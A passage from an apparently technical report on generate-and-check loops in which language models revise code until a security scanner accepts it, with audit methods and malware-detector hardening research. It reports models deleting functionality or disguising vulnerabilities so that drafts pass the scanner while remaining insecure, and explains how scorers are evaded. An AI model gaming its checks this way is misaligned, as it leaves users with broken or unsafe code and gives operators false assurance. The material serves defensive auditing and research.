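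Dai and colleagues read 63 programs that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, another model from 2024, had written with PromSec. Each original program had worked but contained a vulnerability, while the new version raised no alerts but didn't work. In 92% of them, the model had simply removed the risky code. In the rest, it hadn't followed the instructions.

This shows how PromSec breaks programs, but not how often the loop disguises them, because the researchers chose only cases where the final program didn't work. Their percentages imply that the model originally wrote 146 working but vulnerable programs, of which these 63 are 43%. Any disguised code would be among the other 83, which the researchers didn't sort this way.

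PromSec also broke about 70% of the programs that had worked from the start and had no Bandit alerts. Much of the damage therefore probably came from how it rewrites prompts rather than from pressure to satisfy the scanner. A loop that only returns the scanner's alerts to the model might do less damage.

One result hints at a gain that exists only for the scanner in the loop. On a second set of tasks, PromSec made the code of two models, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, more secure according to Bandit, the scanner in its loop, but less secure according to Bearer, which the loop doesn't use. Selection for disguise would produce this pattern, but so would a rewrite that fixes a weakness Bandit detects and introduces a different one that only Bearer detects.

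The same researchers also checked by hand how reliable the scanners' verdicts were, using code that Mistral had written after training with SVEN, a method that involves no loop. The text mentions 44 programs, but the results table adds up to 42, half of them vulnerable.

| Scorer | Vulnerable programs missed, of 21 | Safe programs flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 19 | 0 |
| Bandit | 18 | 2 |
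| Bearer | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, a language model | 0 | 21 |

CodeQL passed 40 of the 42 programs, and 19 of those 40 were vulnerable. The programs that passed were therefore vulnerable almost as often (47.5%) as the full set (50%). Llama flagged every program, so a loop that used it as the risk scorer might never return any code.

These programs show what scanners miss in ordinary generated code, but not what they miss after a loop has revised it. They also show that vulnerable code may pass a scanner without a loop disguising it. If CodeQL misses nine out of ten vulnerable programs, most vulnerable first drafts will pass without revision.

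### Loops that improved the code

Revising code to satisfy a scanner does not always lead to widespread deletion. Kadam describes a loop by Blyth and colleagues that returned alerts from Bandit and Pylint, a code-quality checker, to GPT-4o as comments on the relevant lines. The loop kept a revision only if its overall score did not fall and it passed every test. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. Widespread deletion would have lowered the pass rate. However, Bandit both guided the loop and measured the result, so some revisions may have hidden a fault from it instead of fixing it.

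Kadam finds that, across the review's studies of tool feedback, these loops reliably reduce alerts from the tool that drives them. Most of the loops that didn't require code to pass tests either made it less correct or didn't measure correctness. In a study of a system called CORE, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, though reviewers can reject code for reasons unrelated to security.

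Kadam also ran a scanner loop on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Each round gave the model up to three alerts, with security alerts first. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the task's tests and reduced the number of alerts. For comparison, each model also wrote four separate drafts, and a program picked the best one using the same tests and scanners. Both methods could use up to four model calls per task.

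The first table gives the share of programs with at least one security alert, on 470 Python tasks. Lower is better.

| Model | One draft | Best of four | Scanner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9% | 37.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7% | 38.3% | 16.5% |

The second gives the share of programs that both worked and withstood real attacks, so higher is better. The programs were written for BaxBench, a set of 392 server software tasks.

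| Model | One draft | Best of four | Scanner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.4% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30.2% | 37.1% | 36.3% |

The loop probably made the code more secure. Tested security was higher than with a single draft for all four models, although only the gains for the two Gemma models exceeded the margin of error.

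The comparison with best-of-four is more informative about disguise, because the model receives the scanner's alerts only in the loop. With that information, the loop left fewer than half as many flagged programs as best-of-four, but its code was not clearly more secure when attacked. Much of the extra improvement in the scan results was therefore not matched by better security in the attack tests.

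The difference doesn't measure how many programs were disguised, because the two tables use different tasks and the scanners look for many weaknesses that the attacks don't test. Many of the alerts may also have been false, as most were in the RiskyPy example from section 1. When a model rewrites safe code to clear a false alarm, the score improves even though the code is no safer and nothing has been disguised.

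The loop did somewhat better on nine further models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. On CWEval, another set of security tests, it scored between 0.5 points below and 7.2 points above best-of-four. These are the only experiments in this section that include models from 2026. The others used models from 2023 to 2025, which are well behind current ones, so the rates of broken or weakened code in those experiments are a poor guide to what a loop would produce today.

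The gap between scan results and tested security also appears outside loops. Kadam compared 29 published methods for producing more secure code, all on Gemma 4 31B. Compared with best-of-*n* with about four drafts, a rule-based detector flagged less code from 23 of the methods, but only 6 of the 29 produced more code that was both secure and working.

### How far the comparison with malware holds

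Unlike malware revision, these coding loops did not require the harm to survive. The difference shrinks when the requested function is itself the risk. Dai and colleagues describe a task that asks for a program to run a backup script supplied by the user. The generated code runs the script without checking it for malicious commands, and CodeQL raises no alert. A program that refused to run any script would be safe but would not do the task. The harm must also survive if the person requesting the code wants it to be harmful.

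A coding loop also differs from malware revision when safe code is easy to write. On BaxBench, 59% of Claude Opus 5.5's first drafts worked and withstood the attacks, compared with 26% for gpt-oss-120b, so a stronger generator will more often produce a safe draft. Safe code is harder to write in larger projects. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects, the frontier models that Kadam tested had pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

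The scorer must also accept safe code. In the hand check, Llama 3.3 flagged every safe program. With a scorer like that, writing safe code doesn't help the generator pass, so the generator has to find code that the scorer rates differently, whether or not it is any safer, much as a malware search does.

Many malware searches use the detector's score to choose the next change, and the best-of-four comparison shows that feedback also makes a language model much better at producing code that passes a scanner. But a model that gets only a score doesn't learn what must change. With an alert that identifies the weakness and the line, it can apply the standard repair, which language models have seen many times. A loop that returns only a risk score is therefore more like a malware search than one that returns detailed alerts, even though it gives the model less information.

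Without tests of the program's function, deleting the risky code is an easy way to pass the scanner, as PromSec showed. Requiring the program to work removes that option and leaves repair and disguise. This makes the loop more like malware revision, where the researchers also have to preserve what the program does. But the one direct comparison gives no sign that such tests encourage disguise. When Chen and colleagues added unit tests to the Semgrep gate, hidden losses occurred in 12 chains instead of 20, although that difference could also be chance. A test that attacks the program also makes disguise harder, at least for the attacks it includes.

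A coding loop therefore most resembles malware revision when the task needs the behaviour that the scorer flags, the scorer rejects the safe ways of providing it, and the tests check only whether the code works. The resemblance is weakest when a standard repair exists, the scorer accepts it, and someone tests the result for security.

The web-server tasks from section 1 come close to the second situation, but the models nearly always broke the server instead of working around the scanner's rule. A required test that contacted the server from another machine would have ruled out breaking the server, and the few remaining cases can't show what the models would have done under such a test.

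## Testing whether a given loop passes disguised code

Published rates can't tell an operator how much disguised code a particular loop delivers, because that depends on its own tasks, generator and scorer. The operator has to check a sample of what the loop delivers. An audit takes six steps:

1. Log every draft with its score and attempt number, including rejected drafts.
2. Draw a sample from the drafts that passed.
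3. Check the sample in a way that plays no part in the loop.
4. Test whether each draft works as well as whether it is safe.
5. Report the results by attempt number.
6. Compare them with the first drafts and with a filter that stops on rejection.

### What to log and where to sample

The log should hold the full text of each draft, the feedback the generator received, and the versions of the generator and scorer. It should also mark drafts the scorer could not parse, because a scanner raises no alerts on such code. Bruni and colleagues discarded these drafts so that invalid code would not count as secure.

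The sample has to come from drafts that passed the classifier. Vendors usually measure a miss rate on fresh code, which doesn't show how much of the delivered code is harmful (section 2). Disguised code is also more common among harmful drafts that pass than among fresh harmful drafts, so a check that does well on fresh drafts may do badly on those that passed.

### How many drafts to check

Suppose an auditor checks *n* passing drafts and finds no harm. If the true harmful share is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives as the exact 95% upper limit for a trial that sees no adverse events. The limit is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic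 reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

Finding no harmful drafts in 300 checks supports the claim that the true rate is below 1%, while finding none in 100 supports only a claim that it is below 3%. One harmful draft among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Even a loop with a true rate of 0.5% would produce no harmful drafts in 300 checks only 22% of the time, so an operator who hopes to show a rate below 1% should plan to check more than 300 drafts.

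The limit covers only harm that the check can find. If the check catches half of the harmful drafts, 300 clean results support a limit of 2%. If it catches 5%, as the scanners did on SecEvalPlus in section 1, the same results support a limit of only 20%.

The rule also assumes independent drafts, but 300 drafts for 30 similar requests are far from independent. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran 2,705 trials on only 31 tasks. They treated the task as the unit of evidence, and none of their comparisons between methods reached statistical significance.

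### Choosing a held-out check

Early work on automatic software repair showed that passing the loop's own tests is weak evidence that code is correct. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) describes a study of three early systems that searched for patches until a program passed its tests. The study found that the overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong.

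The same problem occurs in security repair. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that accepts a patch once the attack that exposed the vulnerability stops working. In 41% of runs, the researchers found another attack on the same vulnerability that succeeded against an accepted patch. A held-out check therefore has to include tests that the loop did not use.

Liang and colleagues included a held-out check in their experiment. Each task had visible tests, which the loop could use, and hidden tests, which ran once after the loop stopped. The hidden tests covered different types of attack and behaviour, not just different input values. For 22 of the tasks, the researchers also checked the tests themselves. A secure program had to pass all of them, and a version with the same function but a known vulnerability had to fail at least one. An auditor can use such pairs to estimate how much harm the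 held-out check finds.

Human reviewers can judge harm that no test covers, but they differ in strictness. Two experts labelled 50 programs for Lunghi and colleagues, and one called 30 secure while the other called only 17 secure. They disagreed on 17 programs, and the first expert was more lenient on 15 of them. Reviewers should therefore agree on a definition of harm beforehand, and should not see the score or the attempt number. If they still disagree, the auditor can report the result under both sets of labels.

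### When the held-out check is a language model

Language models are cheap reviewers, but they tend to accept too much. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of unreliable verifiers, reports that one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. A checker with fixed rules accepted no wrong answers on the same problems and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some learned scorers instead reject too much. One reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

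Simple patterns can make this much worse. When researchers gave judges responses that contained only a symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no real answer, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, and o1 6.0%. In the worst case, the acceptance rate reached 95.1%. These models are old, and their rates differ too much to predict the rate for a current judge. According to the review, larger judges are not reliably safer. An auditor can measure the weakness directly by adding empty programs and programs written for other tasks to the sample. A judge that rates these as safe and working is not reading the code closely enough to serve as a check.

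How many errors a checker catches also depends on the generator. In one study, the share of wrong answers caught by a judge without a reference answer fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. *Checking the Checkers* therefore recommends measuring a verifier's errors on the outputs of the model it will check, at both the start and the end of training. For a loop, this means repeating the audit whenever the generator changes.

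### Two scorers that miss the same code

A second scorer helps only if it catches some of the harmful drafts that the first one misses. If each scorer misses 20% of harmful drafts, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but the full 20% do when they miss the same drafts.

Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is 4% + 16% × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two scorers' misses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among language models that picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two code scorers with that correlation would jointly miss 13% of harmful drafts, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

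Even unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models how the sentences in each pair were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

The code scanners Semgrep and Bandit overlap simply because they have rules for many of the same patterns, as Lunghi and colleagues point out. In one of their tests, a loop guided only by Bandit cut the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs with Semgrep alerts from 75% to 8%, but the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 35% to 31%. The drop in Semgrep alerts was therefore not independent confirmation that the code had improved.

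The overlap between the two scorers' misses is easiest to measure on the harmful drafts that the first scorer passed and the held-out check caught. The auditor runs the second scorer on these drafts and multiplies the share it also passes by the first scorer's miss rate to get the joint miss rate. For example, if the first scorer misses 20% of harmful drafts and the second scorer passes 60% of those, the joint miss rate is 20% × 60% = 12%.

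A good loop yields few harmful survivors, which makes the second scorer hard to test. If an audit finds six and the second scorer catches them all, the scorer's miss rate on such code could still be as high as 39%. It makes sense to keep every harmful survivor and reuse the collection in later audits, as long as nobody trains or tunes a scorer on it.

Estimating the correlation from a general set of labelled examples takes less work, and about 100 examples were enough for some of Hossain and colleagues' methods. But an average correlation can hide a group of judges that fail together. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that judges with a shared bias were wrong on the same items. Majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between the judges' votes across all items fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Counting shared misses directly avoids this problem.

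### Telling disguise, removal and repair apart

Falling risk scores fit several explanations. The held-out check and the tests of function help to separate them.

| What the revisions did | Risk scores | Harm found by the held-out check | Tests of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised the harm | Fall | Does not fall | Still pass |
| Emptied the code | Fall | Often falls | Fail more often |
| Repaired the fault | Fall | Falls | Still pass |
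| Cleared false alarms | Fall | Does not fall | Still pass |

Disguise and cleared false alarms look the same in these totals. To separate them, the auditor has to check some of the rejected drafts too. If the rejected draft was safe, the revision cleared a false alarm. If it was harmful, and the draft that passed works but has the same fault, the loop disguised the fault. If the old fault is gone but another remains, the loop repaired the old one but still delivered harmful code.

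Code can do better on the scanner used to guide it without a similar gain on a held-out check. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons between unguided code and code from methods that used scanner alerts. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the share that worked and were secure according to the language-model judge rose significantly in only two.

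Their figures also give a minimum for disguised code. If 49% of programs work and raise no alerts, but only 30% work and are secure, then at least 19% must work and raise no alerts but be insecure. The table applies this calculation to a loop that revised programs until Semgrep raised no alerts, for up to five rounds. The starting figures in the last column come from the study's counts of insecure programs that the scanners missed.

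| Share of programs, before → after | Work | Work, no alerts | Work and secure | Work, no alerts, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83% → 55% | 19% → 49% | 35% → 30% | 9% → at least 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73% → 47% | 18% → 47% | 32% → 27% | 8% → 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96% → 72% | 10% → 58% | 53% → 62% | 3% → no useful minimum |

For the two Qwen models, the share of insecure programs that scanners no longer detected roughly doubled, while many other programs stopped working, so the same loop produced both disguised and broken code. With DeepSeek, more programs both worked and were secure, a sign of repair, although many also broke. The evidence for disguise is limited. The smaller Qwen model's count of undetected insecure programs rose from 6 to 14 out of 73, which could be chance, and the larger model's figures combine three runs of the same 73 tasks. The judge's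 verdicts are also uncertain, and some of these programs may have lost the fault behind the alert but kept another. An operator who relies on the scanner would still deliver code like this.

A failed functional test doesn't always mean that the model removed something. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) examined six server tasks on which code written to security requirements failed tests that ordinary code passed. In four of them, the code was stricter than the task allowed. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a shorter one. The auditor should read a sample of the failures before concluding that the model emptied the code.

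Functional tests can also expose patches that don't fix the vulnerability. *PatchBench* (2026) checks whether patches written by AI agents leave a program's output unchanged on harmless inputs. Without that check, the agents' apparent success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. The researchers read all 18 patches from one agent, Codex, that failed only this check, and none had fixed the vulnerability.

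Real improvement should show up in tests that the scorer did not influence. *SecCodePRM* (2026) used a learned security scorer to choose among drafts, then tested the results for function and security. The share that worked rose by 11%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by 13%, which would not happen if the loop were only disguising or deleting code.

### Results by attempt number

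When tasks differ in difficulty, wrong passes become more common with each attempt (section 2), so a single overall rate can hide a high rate among later attempts. A random sample will include few passes from those attempts. The next table uses the illustrative mix from section 2, with 9,900 easy tasks and 100 tasks that have no safe drafts, and assumes the loop stops after five attempts.

| Attempt | Passing drafts in the log | Expected in a random sample of 300 | 95% upper limit if every passing draft is clean |
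|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,601 | 259 | 0.03% |
| Second | 1,149 | 35 | 0.3% |
| Third | 160 | 5 | 1.9% |
| Fourth | 28 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Fifth | 10 | 0.3 | 26% |

On average, the sample contains about one draft from the fourth and fifth attempts combined. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups in drug trials. It applies to subgroups here too, so a claim of "below 1%" for fourth-attempt passes needs 300 of them. At this rate, the loop would have to process about 106,000 tasks to produce them.

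The practical approach is to check every late pass and sample only the early ones. Checking all 28 fourth-attempt passes shows how many in this log were disguised, but still leaves an upper limit of 10% on the rate among future ones. Grouping fourth and later attempts together helps a little. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor must weight each group by its share of all passes, because the late drafts would otherwise count far too much.

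An overall failure rate can hide a higher rate among revised drafts, as it did in an experiment by Liang and colleagues. In 465 runs, 213 first drafts passed the visible tests, and 12 of these (5.6%) failed a hidden test of function or security. With up to two guided revisions, 360 drafts passed the visible tests, and 50 of these (13.9%) failed a hidden test. The loop did not revise first drafts that passed, so the 38 extra failures all came from the 147 revised drafts that passed, a failure rate of 26%.

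The revisions were still useful. In 80 runs, the first draft failed the hidden tests and the final draft passed them, and no run went from passing to failing. But among drafts that passed the visible tests, revised drafts were more than four times as likely as first drafts to fail a hidden test.

### Comparing the loop with doing less

The log already has the data needed to compare the loop with a filter that stops on rejection, because that filter would have delivered exactly the first drafts that passed. The auditor can count safe deliveries, harmful deliveries and unanswered requests for both designs over the same tasks. To compare the loop with unfiltered first drafts, the auditor must also check whether the first drafts that the scorer rejected were harmful. Without those checks, the auditor can't tell how much harm the scorer removed or how much safe code it rejected.

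Small comparisons are rarely conclusive. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* compared ways of giving a model security instructions on 28 tasks, and estimated only about a 14% chance of detecting a difference of 12.5 percentage points. An auditor needs about 430 drafts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful deliveries from 5% to 10%, and about 2,300 for a rise from 1% to 2%. An audit of 300 drafts can therefore put an upper limit on the loop's rate of harmful deliveries but still be too small to show whether the loop is safer than the filter.

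### Why the test data should be new

A learned scorer's training data may include public test programs and their correct verdicts. If so, its miss rate on those programs will understate its miss rate on new code. *Checking the Checkers* gives an example from mathematics. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training the Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, but such gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

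Scanners with fixed rules can have a similar advantage. Some tasks in SecurityEval, one of the two task collections that Bruni and colleagues used, come from the example code for the scanners CodeQL and Sonar. A scanner is likely to detect faults that its makers chose as examples.

The safest test data are drafts that the loop's own generator wrote after the scorer's training ended or its rules last changed. An auditor can add vulnerabilities that became public after that date. Later knowledge also helps with labeling. Every antivirus product at first missed the malware described in section 4, and researchers found it only because they scanned the same files again months later. Rechecking an old sample of passing drafts with current tools can reveal misses in the same way.

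## Making the scorer harder to fool

An operator whose audit finds disguised code among the passing drafts can try to improve the scorer. Malware researchers have built several defences for their detectors and measured how well they work and how much they reduce ordinary detection. But a code scorer has to accept code that has been repaired, which a malware detector never has to do, and some defences that block malware would also block repaired code.

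### Training on what gets through

Adversarial training uses the scorer's own failures to improve it. Somebody searches for harmful programs that the scorer passes, adds them to the training data with the correct label, retrains the scorer, and searches again. In symbols, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here f_θ is the scorer, θ is the settings that training adjusts, x is a program from the training data, and y is its correct label. Δ(x) contains every version of x that the permitted changes can produce. The loss L is large when the score is far from the label. The inner part picks the version that the scorer gets most wrong, and the outer part adjusts the settings to minimize the average (E) of these worst losses over the training data.

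No practical search finds the worst version every time, so the scorer learns to resist only the versions the search can find. The formula also gives the original program and every changed version the same label. That is correct for malware if the changes preserve its function. But a revised draft may no longer have its original fault, so someone has to label it again before the scorer can learn from it.

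*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) tested adversarial training on seven Android detectors. It first measured how easily a learned search could evade the detectors by adding pieces of harmless apps to malicious ones. The search was trained on a substitute detector, and the only feedback it got from the real target was whether each version passed. It succeeded on 78.8% of malicious apps within 20 tries, averaged over 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. When the substitute and target had the same design and features, it succeeded on 96.6% and needed fewer than four tries on average.

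Random choices from the same collection of pieces succeeded 59.4% of the time. Hiding the risk score from the generator therefore helps little if the scorer is this fragile.

These rates cover only malware that the detectors caught in its original form. The detectors missed 63.8% of the following year's malware even though it hadn't been modified. The study also relied on the known effect of each added piece on an app's features, so the rates don't account for modified apps that would fail to run, which was a common problem in the retest described in section 4.

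McFadden and colleagues then retrained the detectors over 15 rounds on the malware that had got through. They tested the retrained detectors with white-box searches, which have full access to the detector, including its scores. On average, the learned search now succeeded 9.9% of the time, and the search by Pierazzi and colleagues from section 4 succeeded 16.3% of the time. However, the second search still evaded one detector 51.2% of the time.

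The choice of training examples made a large difference. When detectors were trained on the results of Pierazzi and colleagues' search, that search still evaded them 35.6% of the time, and the learned search evaded them 62.4% of the time. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the older search keeps reusing a small set of changes. For the same reason, training a code scorer on many near-copies of one disguised draft would probably help little.

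The training somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. In the first month after training, the average F1 fell from 80.4 to 74.8. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct.

### How the protection wears off

The protection depended heavily on which changes the hardening covered. In one experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the available changes. The learned search succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half, and 91.3% when it could use all the changes.

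*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports a similar limit for two unrelated kinds of change: tiny alterations to every pixel of a program represented as an image, and alterations to the program's structure. Training against the structural changes gave no protection against the pixel changes, and the reverse gave no consistent protection.

A code generator can write the same function in far more ways than these experiments allowed, so a new model, or even a new prompt instruction, may have the same effect as the second half of the changes.

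Regular updates can also undo the protection. Detectors need them because malware and harmless apps both change over time. McFadden and colleagues followed five versions of the detectors for three years. The updated versions learned from 400 newly labelled apps each month.

| Version of the detectors | Average F1 over three years | White-box success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
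| Original, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened, ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, updates that also include evasive malware | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates brought the hardened detectors' F1 close to that of the others, but the success rate climbed from 0.1% to 19.4%. Mixing evasive malware into the updates prevented nearly all of this increase and lowered F1 by less than a point compared with ordinary updates to the original detectors. Every retraining of a code scorer should therefore include some of the disguised drafts its maintainers have found, apart from those they reserve for audits (section 6).

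An attacker who adapts would probably succeed more often than the table shows, because the searches were fixed in advance. The 9.9% in the earlier test is a better guide to what a fresh search could do.

### A text filter that people tried to beat

The story filter by Ziegler and colleagues is older than the Android work but closer to a coding loop, because it sampled until the classifier accepted a sentence. People labelled every attempted evasion, so an attempt that removed the injury did not count as a failure of the filter.

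The fall in injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, reported in section 1, came from an ordinary classifier with a very strict threshold, before any adversarial training. After three rounds of adversarial training, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the rate at 0.002%, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 0.006%, compared with zero to 0.007% for the original classifier. Each classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 test sentences with injuries, so the experiment could not show whether training had helped on ordinary text.

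Hardening the classifier did help against people who were trying to beat it. With a tool that suggested replacement words, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the hardened one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues also found that sentences that beat the hardened classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so the remaining failures were mostly old weaknesses that training had not removed.

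Doubling the search time is a modest gain, because a program that generates drafts can make a great many attempts in half an hour, even though that is a long time for a person to spend on one sentence.

Most of the benefit in ordinary use came from the strict threshold. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people judged the filtered stories to be about as good as the unfiltered ones. Quality held up only because a story can continue in many ways, so another harmless sentence was usually easy to find. A programming task may have only a few safe solutions, and if a strict threshold rejects them all, the loop ends up in case C of section 2.

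Some stories had few acceptable continuations and used up many more tries than the others. As a result, the classifier rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences proposed during resampling, compared with 25% to 30% of random sentences. For 13 of 5,000 stories, the hardened system found nothing acceptable in 100 tries and returned an empty sentence. This is harmless in a story, but in a programming task an empty output would be non-working code.

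Code is also harder to label. Two people labelled each attempted evasion of the story filter, and a third settled disagreements. The two security experts who judged code in section 6 often disagreed. Training on such uncertain labels could teach the scorer to reject safe code as readily as to catch disguised code.

### Voting over incomplete copies

Adversarial training can't rule out that a search nobody has tried would fool the scorer. Randomised smoothing can rule this out for small enough changes to a program. It makes many copies of the program, blanks out random parts of each, scores every copy, and takes the majority verdict. A change to one small part can affect only the copies that still contain that part.

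Suppose a program has 50 chunks and each copy keeps five at random. If the classifier labels 95% of all possible copies malicious, altering one chunk can change the verdict on at most the 10% of copies that contain it, so at least 85% are still labeled malicious. Altering five chunks can affect about 42% of copies, which leaves at least 53%, still a majority. Altering six can affect 49%, which might leave only 46%, so the guarantee covers at most five altered chunks. Within that limit, it holds for any alteration and any underlying classifier.

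*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a smoothing scheme for whole program files. Its robustness guarantees cover both overwritten chunks and inserted material.

Scoring every possible copy is impractical, so the guarantee has to allow for sampling error. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) score 50 copies and use the Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion. Even if all 50 copies count as malicious, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 93%. Scoring each draft 50 times also adds to the running cost, particularly when the scorer is a large language model.

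Keeping less of the program in each copy allows a wider guarantee but gives the classifier less information. Giri and colleagues blank out groups of features instead of chunks of the file, and keep 80% of the groups. By the counting argument above, changing one group could then affect 80% of the votes, which is too many for any guarantee without further assumptions about how the change alters the features.

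The limit on size comes from research on images, where an attacker who wants to fool a classifier without a person noticing can only change the picture slightly. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that this reasoning fails for malware, because the victim never looks at the contents of the file. A program can double in size or change throughout and still steal the same passwords. Gimenez and colleagues add that smoothing considerably reduced accuracy in an earlier study of Windows malware.

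The limit suits a coding loop even less. A blind retry rewrites the whole program, so every chunk can differ from the rejected draft, and a guarantee for five chunks doesn't apply. A guided retry may change only a few lines, but those lines may be the repair. The upload function in section 1 needed only a short check on the filename. If the guarantee covered a change of that size, the repaired function would get the same verdict as the vulnerable one, and the loop would reject it.

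### Scores that can only rise

Monotone classifiers remove the limit on size. They rely instead on the direction in which a change can move the score.

Gimenez and colleagues start with a set of permitted changes and write P ≤ P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. Let φ(P) be the program's features, f the scorer and τ the threshold at which it calls a program malicious. Suppose that the permitted changes can raise features but never lower them, and that f never falls when a feature rises. If P scores at least τ, then

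f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ

and P′ also counts as malicious. The result holds however many changes somebody makes and however much they know about the scorer.

Suppose a scorer uses two features of a program: the number of risky calls and the number of lines that write to a log. Logging lines were more common in the harmless programs of its training data, so they lower the score. The ordinary score is 0.3 × risky calls − 0.1 × logging lines, and a program fails at 0.5 or above. The monotone version can't subtract anything for logging, so its score is 0.3 × risky calls.

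| Program (illustrative) | Risky calls | Logging lines | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful program | 2 | 0 | 0.6, fails | 0.6, fails |
| The same, with logging added | 2 | 2 | 0.4, passes | 0.6, fails |
| Safe program with thorough logging | 2 | 5 | 0.1, passes | 0.6, fails |
| Harmful program, rewritten with one risky call fewer | 1 | 0 | 0.3, passes | 0.3, passes |

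The monotone score stops the trick in the second row, but it raises a false alarm in the third because it ignores signs of harmlessness. The guarantee does not cover the fourth row, because the rewrite lowered a feature.

### The price in detection

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured this tradeoff on about 225,000 Android apps. They trained ordinary and monotone versions of several detectors on apps from 2021, then tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating the detectors monthly. In one test, they used a white-box search to add pieces of harmless apps to all the malware, and included the altered malware in the updates.

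| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, under attack | Detected malware that evaded it under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Monotone version | 23.6 | 23.6 | 0% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1 | 9.1 | 80.7% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| Herzog and colleagues' design, not monotone | 48.1 | 36.7 | 24.5% |
| MalSets, its monotone version | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |

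No addition got any malware past a monotone detector. Without an attack, though, the monotone versions in the table lost between 20% and 37% of their F1, and a monotone neural network not included in the table lost 65%. MalSets lost almost ten points without an attack and was only slightly ahead of its ordinary counterpart under attack. Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on how often a person or a search is optimizing against the scorer.

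MalSets loses less than the other monotone detectors partly because of how it combines evidence. It converts each feature into a list of numbers, keeps the highest number in each position across the whole app, and adds these maximums using weights that can't be negative. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them, and many weak features can't accumulate as they would in a plain sum.

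The detector also reads features that did not exist when it was trained. This matters because if a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't catch the malware without a false alarm. With the usual list of 10,000 features, 32% of the malware had such a harmless counterpart. When the detector could read every feature, only 3% did.

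Small tests can completely hide the drop in detection that comes with making a classifier harder to fool. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 99% for monotone classifiers on a small collection of PDF files, but notes that an earlier monotone classifier detected only 62% of malware over time in a collection of more than 1.1 million programs.

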